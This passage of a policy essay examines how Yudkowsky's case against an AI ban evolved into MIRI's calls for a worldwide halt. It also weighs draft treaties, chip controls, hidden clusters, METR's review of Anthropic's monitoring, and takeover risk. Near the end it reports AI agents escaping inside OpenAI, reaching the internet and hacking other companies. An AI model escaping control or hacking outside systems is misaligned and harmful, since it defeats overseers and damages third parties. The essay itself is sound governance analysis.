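He did not extend this self-criticism to his view of regulators. In the same essay he cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year by screening out harmful medicines and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones. These figures support suspicion of drug regulators, but they are a poor guide to AI as Yudkowsky understood it, because a society can survive a bad drug and withdraw it. He himself recalled the writer Jerry Pournelle's warning that in space, a person who is careless just once in sealing a pressure suit will die.

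By then he had also lost confidence that he was ready to build an AI. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled realising that he had to stop and admit, "I don't know how to do this yet." Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on solving it first was unlikely to win. Yudkowsky replied that the AI researchers who warned him about losing the race had not understood even the basic problems, and that nobody could see what the problem required without first setting aside thoughts of rivals and time pressure.

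That may be good advice for a researcher, but it does not slow down rivals. Yudkowsky's 2001 argument for speed had assumed the opposite of Legg's forecast. If Legg was right, a careful team would lose, and the remaining hope was to restrain the other teams.

Yudkowsky's institute doubted that hope. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) cited Joy's proposal and replied that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive global treaty "difficult to enforce". But they recommended research on international cooperation to avoid an arms race, which the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win. In 2001, by contrast, Yudkowsky had expected a project to gain little speed by skipping safety.

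Yudkowsky and his colleagues still planned to build the AI themselves. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the transcript of a meeting with a large grant-maker, records Yudkowsky's view that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem and that the mission was to "just go do it".

### Neither a ban nor a Friendly AI

By June 2022 Yudkowsky no longer expected anyone to succeed. His essay "AGI Ruin", which MIRI also hosts, listed reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) would kill everyone. He would have accepted an AGI that did one world-changing task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thought the field was not on course to achieve even that. He wrote that researchers could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from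 a hundred years in the future. Without one, they would have to get untested ideas right on the first attempt that mattered, because a failure would leave nobody to try again.

He still held that humanity could not simply "decide not to build AGI", because graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that run most AI) were everywhere and researchers kept improving and publishing the algorithms. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If every powerful developer held back, that would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely "across the whole Earth". This repeats his 2001 argument that ever weaker groups would become able to build an AI.

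The solution he described was a "pivotal" act, in which the first developers use an AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. His example was an AI that burns all the GPUs in the world. He did not recommend this, but offered it as a mild overestimate of the power required. An AI that could do this could also kill everyone, so the developers would need the skill in alignment (making an AI pursue the intended goals) that he said they lacked.

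Yudkowsky still believed that a ban was infeasible, but he was no longer confident that a careful project could succeed. By his 2001 reasoning, this meant that even a ban with little chance of working could be the safer choice.

### Grace's case for slowing down

Six months later, Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, questioned the other premise in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She found it odd that people who would try to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness dismissed political coordination as too ambitious. She saw no clear evidence that slowing AI was the harder task.

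Grace's main evidence was that societies often hold back valuable technologies out of concern for safety or ethics. She listed nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and the genetic alteration of humans, which few countries pursue even though no international agreement forbids it. She also cited the FDA's ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Yudkowsky had cited the FDA's caution as a harm of regulation, but Grace used it as evidence that regulation can stop a technology.

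Most of Grace's examples are of technologies that societies slowed or confined. One illicit gene-editing experiment does not endanger everyone, but Yudkowsky claimed that one illicit superintelligence would. Grace had two replies to arguments of this kind. She thought people worried about AI tended to dismiss any obstacle that would only delay it. She also argued that developers would have no reason to build a technology they understood would ruin them. On that view, coordination depends largely on convincing developers and governments of the danger, and an agreement would not have to restrain everyone against their own interests. It would still have to deal with people who remained unconvinced, or who cared more about a chance of success than about the risk.

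### The demand for a worldwide halt

On 29 March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for *TIME* magazine published the same day, thought this better than nothing but did not sign, because the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wrote that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years. He asked for:

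- an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries
- the closure of all the large GPU clusters, the computer farms where companies refine the most powerful AIs
- a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, which would fall over the years as algorithms became more efficient
- a register of every GPU sold
- immediate multinational agreements to keep the forbidden work from moving abroad

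Yudkowsky wanted to exempt AI trained only for biology, but was willing to drop the exemption if it complicated matters. The falling ceiling on computing power partly addresses Hibbard's worry about an AI that needs very little hardware.

The enforcement clause drew the most attention. If a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, Yudkowsky wanted governments to fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to put preventing extinction by AI ahead of preventing a full nuclear exchange, and he wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of such an exchange if that reduced the risk from large training runs. In 2000 he had told Eugene Leitl that a mistaken attack on a laboratory would be deliberate murder. His new proposal left the decision to governments enforcing a public rule, but still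 allowed them to bomb a country that had never accepted the rule.

Yudkowsky gave his reasons in an interview the next day. He had assumed that a halt had no popular support, and he still thought governments were very unlikely to adopt one. But friends had told him that people outside the technology industry, on hearing of the danger from AI, often suggested that nobody build it, and he thought it would be foolish and undignified not to even say what should happen. He agreed that existing systems were not yet dangerous. But GPT-4 had gone somewhat beyond what he expected from its method, and he feared that by the next generation, companies would have built AI into everything, making a halt harder to achieve. Better algorithms would also keep making a fixed amount of computing power more dangerous, so a later limit would gain less time.

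The interviewer asked where a pause would lead, as Yudkowsky had once asked Leitl. Yudkowsky did not expect a few years to be enough to solve alignment. He hoped a pause would give people time to make humans more intelligent. One long shot he mentioned was scanning brains and upgrading the uploads, which he called dangerous but less lethal than AI. Leitl had given him a similar answer in 2001.

MIRI gave a similar political explanation for its own change of course. In a January 2024 update, it wrote that policymakers and the public were discussing extinction from AI far more than before, and that governments therefore seemed more likely to pass meaningful regulation. For this reason, it had made an international halt one of its objectives in 2023.

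Others have inferred a technical cause. Wei Dai (2025), a long-standing critic of MIRI's strategy, wrote in the post *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that MIRI abandoned its plan to build a Friendly AI mainly because of new evidence that alignment was hard. Another participant in the discussion, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, thought MIRI had given up after a period of confidential research failed. These accounts fit the despair of "AGI Ruin" and explain why Yudkowsky stopped recommending the 2001 alternative to a ban, but they don't explain why he began to recommend a ban in 2023, nine months after writing that nobody could simply decide not to build AGI. The best evidence for that change is his own statement that he had heard the public might support a ban.

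## The 2001 objections tested against the proposals and laws of 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky's 2023 demand for a halt took up a few paragraphs of a magazine article, and longer versions followed in 2025. That September he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller arguing that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The book's website has a draft treaty for governments, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose writers say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. In November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a model agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its four authors, who do not include Yudkowsky, belong to MIRI's Technical Governance Team.

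The two drafts have the same training limits and much of the same wording, but they differ over who decides. The book's version creates a new international agency, whose 15-country council decides most questions by majority vote. The model agreement puts the United States and China in charge, each with a veto, because they lead the field and no halt could work without both. Both drafts are detailed enough to test Yudkowsky's 2001 objections to a ban against them.

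### How the model agreement would work

The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations (FLOP). DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, used about three times that many, so the limit is lower than what companies were already using. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors would see the code and data and allow only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Companies could keep running their existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

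Counting operations requires knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and move it into a monitored facility if it was not already in one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares had named eight as clearly safe. Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work to confirm that nobody was training a forbidden model. Other rules would prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into better AI chips.

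MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes how enforcement would escalate. A country accused of a violation would have five days to respond. The council could then demand extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. Targeted cyber or military attacks would be a last resort, and the attackers would have to state their reasons publicly and stop once the forbidden work stopped. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, and the others could use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to build a superintelligence.

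Hibbard had proposed many of these measures in 2003, including the operation threshold, the chip controls and the inspectorate. The MIRI team left out his requirement that the AI have a particular goal.

### Countries that refuse

Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that a ban covering most of the world would only hand AI to the rest. Scher and colleagues accept this and estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an American and Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would gain a couple of years.

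They answer that a country outside the agreement would still need chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90% of the market for the advanced processors inside them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits. Two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory the chips use. Coalition members would refuse to sell chips or chip-making machines to outsiders but could keep using both under supervision, which would give a reluctant government a reason to join.

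This is good evidence against the 2001 premise that nobody could restrain the growth of computing power. A "lone hacker in a basement" cannot build a chip factory. The evidence could weaken, though, because China is developing its own supply chain and a blockade of new chips does not affect those already sold.

Denying chips also requires a coalition, and in 2001 Yudkowsky thought humanity was not united enough to form one. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, argues that the countries need only share a fear of dying. North Korea defied international law to build nuclear weapons but has not used them, because its leaders do not want to be destroyed.

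Joe Carlsmith's March 2026 essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, develops this reasoning more carefully. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines two rival countries. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival races, you have reason to race too. But if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, so you would want to hold back even without a treaty. Mutual restraint is therefore stable once both sides expect it.

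The stability disappears if one government does not believe in the danger, because it will race whatever the other does. The coalition must then fall back on threats. The website cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent for such threats, and more than eighty years without a large nuclear war as evidence that control can work. Yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons outside the non-proliferation treaty. The world has survived those failures of control, but on MIRI's account it could not survive a single failure to control superintelligence.

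### Secret clusters

The largest cluster that a cheater inside the coalition could legally keep off the register has 16 H100s. Each chip performs about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, but training seldom uses more than half of that speed. Sixteen of them would therefore perform about 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second and take four years to reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The chips run twice as fast in coarser 8-bit arithmetic, which cuts the time to two years, the figure Scher and colleagues give.

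A cheat who hid a larger cluster would have a shorter wait. The times below again assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. The third column shows the time to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a scale that about 30 models had passed by 2025. The last column gives the MIRI team's view of how easily governments could find clusters of about that size.

| H100 chips | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> | Chance of discovery |
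|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | legal to leave unregistered |
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | may be quite difficult to find below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | probably fairly easy to find |

A hundred H100s cost about $3 million at 2025 prices, so a rich individual could break the limit in a few months with a cluster that inspectors might miss. With 2025 methods, the resulting model would be somewhat weaker than the best ones already in use. The scheme is therefore much better at preventing a secret project from overtaking the 2025 frontier than at preventing every violation. In 2001 Yudkowsky treated any violation of a ban as fatal, which was reasonable if a single violation would produce a superintelligence. That standard is too strict for a limit low enough that someone could exceed it and still fall short of the 2025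 frontier.

Under the model agreement, a member may request a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, and the host must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council starts with two members, China and the United States, and decides by consensus, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Each would then have to rely on its own spies, satellites and whistleblowers to catch the other, and on the threat of its response. The council in the book's draft treaty could approve the same inspection by majority vote.

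### Better algorithms and the falling line

In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that the skill needed to build an AI falls as computers improve. The agreement would slow hardware progress by banning research into better chips and letting the council cap chip production. Software progress is the greater threat. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. They warn that if this continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

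At that rate, an ability that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years. Sixteen chips can do 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week, and nobody would need permission. Carlsmith reports an estimate that the computing power required halves every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months, so the hundredfold fall could take anywhere from under three years to nearly eight. A single invention can also reduce the requirement faster than the trend. The transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced it by a factor of about seven.

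The MIRI team proposes lowering the thresholds over time and banning research that reduces the computing power needed for a given capability. Lowering the thresholds only delays the problem, because enforcement then requires finding smaller clusters, and the table shows how quickly that gets harder. A long halt therefore depends on the research ban.

### What inspectors can verify

Yudkowsky also objected to legislation because no court could tell whether an AI was Friendly. The agreement mostly avoids this problem, since inspectors would count chips and estimate operations without having to judge whether an AI is Friendly. The rules also would not force careful projects to adopt a bad theory of safety, which was the harm he feared most from a review board, because they would stop large projects regardless of their theory.

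The research ban is much harder to check. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, tracking their employment and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. They estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track. They concede that a handful of people using ordinary hardware to develop an alternative to current methods could escape notice. Carlsmith thinks a government could deter most such work at home but could seldom be confident that a rival had stopped it. He also thinks the surveillance needed for real confidence would itself be frightening, more so than anything chip controls require.

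Somebody must also judge that a new system is safe before the halt can end. The MIRI team suggests waiting for a research field with a long record of success and an established consensus on its methods. Carlsmith warns that, to show its next AI is safe, an American company might have to reveal its methods to an international body whose staff could pass them to China, and Chinese companies would face the same problem in reverse. Domestic regulators of aircraft or medicines can keep a company's secrets from its competitors, but no equally neutral party exists between rival powers.

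### The laws that legislators wrote

In 2001, Yudkowsky expected lawmakers who regulated AI to demand something like Asimov's laws. So far, American state legislators have not. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires similar frameworks and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to the trade publication The Paypers (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026) describes as a first for any state.

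None of these duties prescribes an AI's goals or forbids the AI to revise them. Developers write their own safety frameworks, and the law requires them to disclose what they wrote. This is close to the informal outside pressure Yudkowsky wanted in 2001, except that the state now compels it. A court can also easily establish whether a company reported an incident within 72 hours.

Yudkowsky's forecast of what regulation would contain was therefore wrong for these three laws. His doubt that regulation would work still holds, because a company could obey all three and still build a dangerous AI. The laws help to the extent that auditors, journalists or officials notice a problem and someone can then make the company act on it.

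### Whether the leading researchers can be trusted

In 2001 Yudkowsky trusted the leading project's researchers more than any regulator. One test of that trust came in October 2026, when METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

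Some of the evidence was confidential, and it led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public material suggested. METR is an outside body, but its access let it learn something the public could not. This counts against Yudkowsky's doubt that outsiders could judge a project, at least on how well its precautions work.

The review is less informative about Yudkowsky's comparison between projects. Anthropic may still be safer than a less able competitor. But the 2001 argument also required the leading team to be good enough for the world to stake its survival on, and METR could not establish that it was.

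### Whether restraint favours the careless

Critics of a halt still make Yudkowsky's argument that it would stop the wrong people. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the AI group EleutherAI, predicted that a pause would drive the work underground and into countries with looser rules. She also warned of a problem that Yudkowsky had not considered in 2001. Safety researchers learn by testing their ideas on the newest models, and during a pause they would have only old ones. When the pause ended, AI could advance rapidly on hardware accumulated in the meantime, with safety research lagging behind.

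Carlsmith supports much of a halt, but his figures provide the strongest evidence for this objection. If the leading developer stops and algorithms keep improving at the recent rate, a rogue project with a tenth of its computing power catches up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips is roughly a hundredth the size of the largest data centres of 2025. Any project that overtook the law-abiding developers would be run by people willing to break the law and take the risk.

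Two things weaken the argument. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a halt, because researchers need many chips for their experiments and most would have lost access to them. The harm from letting a careless project win also depends on how much safer the careful one would have been. If METR is right that current models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, the gap between careful and careless projects may be small once models are more capable. A failed ban would then do less harm than Yudkowsky's 2001 figures implied.

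History offers some support for the fear that restricting research in one country moves it to another. American export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon until 1996, and in 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. After the United States moved to restrict federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research in 2001, the prominent researcher Roger Pedersen left California for Cambridge, though Britain also licensed and inspected such research. In both cases one government restricted the work while other rich, capable countries continued it. These precedents are strong evidence against a pause by the United States alone, but much weaker evidence against a halt that includes every country able to make the chips. Cases of successful restraint are also easy to overlook, because a technology that nobody developed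 leaves few records.

Other critics reject the premise that the danger is great enough to justify any of this. Matthew Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) fault *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for its lack of evidence. If they are right, a ban is a much worse bet. For example, if going ahead carried a 5% risk of extinction and a failed ban carried a 20% risk, a ban would need a 75% chance of success to be worth attempting. A year later Ege Erdil debated the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil saw about a 20% chance that AI progress would accelerate itself and produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance at more than 50%. Patel (2026), who hosted the debate, reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that both men nonetheless agreed that society needs a plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a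 global treaty.

### How long a halt would have to last

Carlsmith tries to weigh the harm of delaying superintelligence against the reduction in risk. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% annual risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if a safe superintelligence would end both, he finds another year's wait worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by about one percentage point, counting only people now alive, or about a tenth of a point, counting humanity's whole future. He thinks the first years of a pause would easily achieve that, but later decades might not.

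He also thinks chip controls could probably hold for a few years, but improving algorithms might well defeat a halt lasting decades. He worries mainly that enforcement would concentrate power in one government or project, and that democracies would lose their lead to authoritarian states. On balance, he wants governments to build the means to halt development and to keep funding technical safety research so that the time gained is useful.

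MIRI wants a much longer halt, potentially lasting decades, and the book's website suggests that eighty years might be enough. If Carlsmith is right about what is feasible and MIRI is right about how hard alignment is, the halt would end before alignment was solved. Advocates of a halt would then still need to answer Yudkowsky's 2001 doubt that a few extra years are worth the risk.

### Yudkowsky's position in September 2026

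Yudkowsky has not softened his position. In *The Problem* (2025), which he co-wrote with Bensinger, tanagrabeast and others, MIRI held that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert catastrophe. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, published on 16 September 2026, the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien stood by the book's warning and gave away 1,000 copies, writing that "we need all hands on deck". They wrote that AI agents had broken loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and begun hacking other companies by July.

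Those events bear on the model agreement, which would let existing models keep running because in August 2025 they did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could do so, limiting training would no longer be enough, and governments would also have to monitor how people use AI, which is more invasive and may be impossible to do reliably. By November 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano wants developers to pause work on frontier algorithms until security and alignment catch up, a pause that inspectors would find harder to verify than any other part of a halt.
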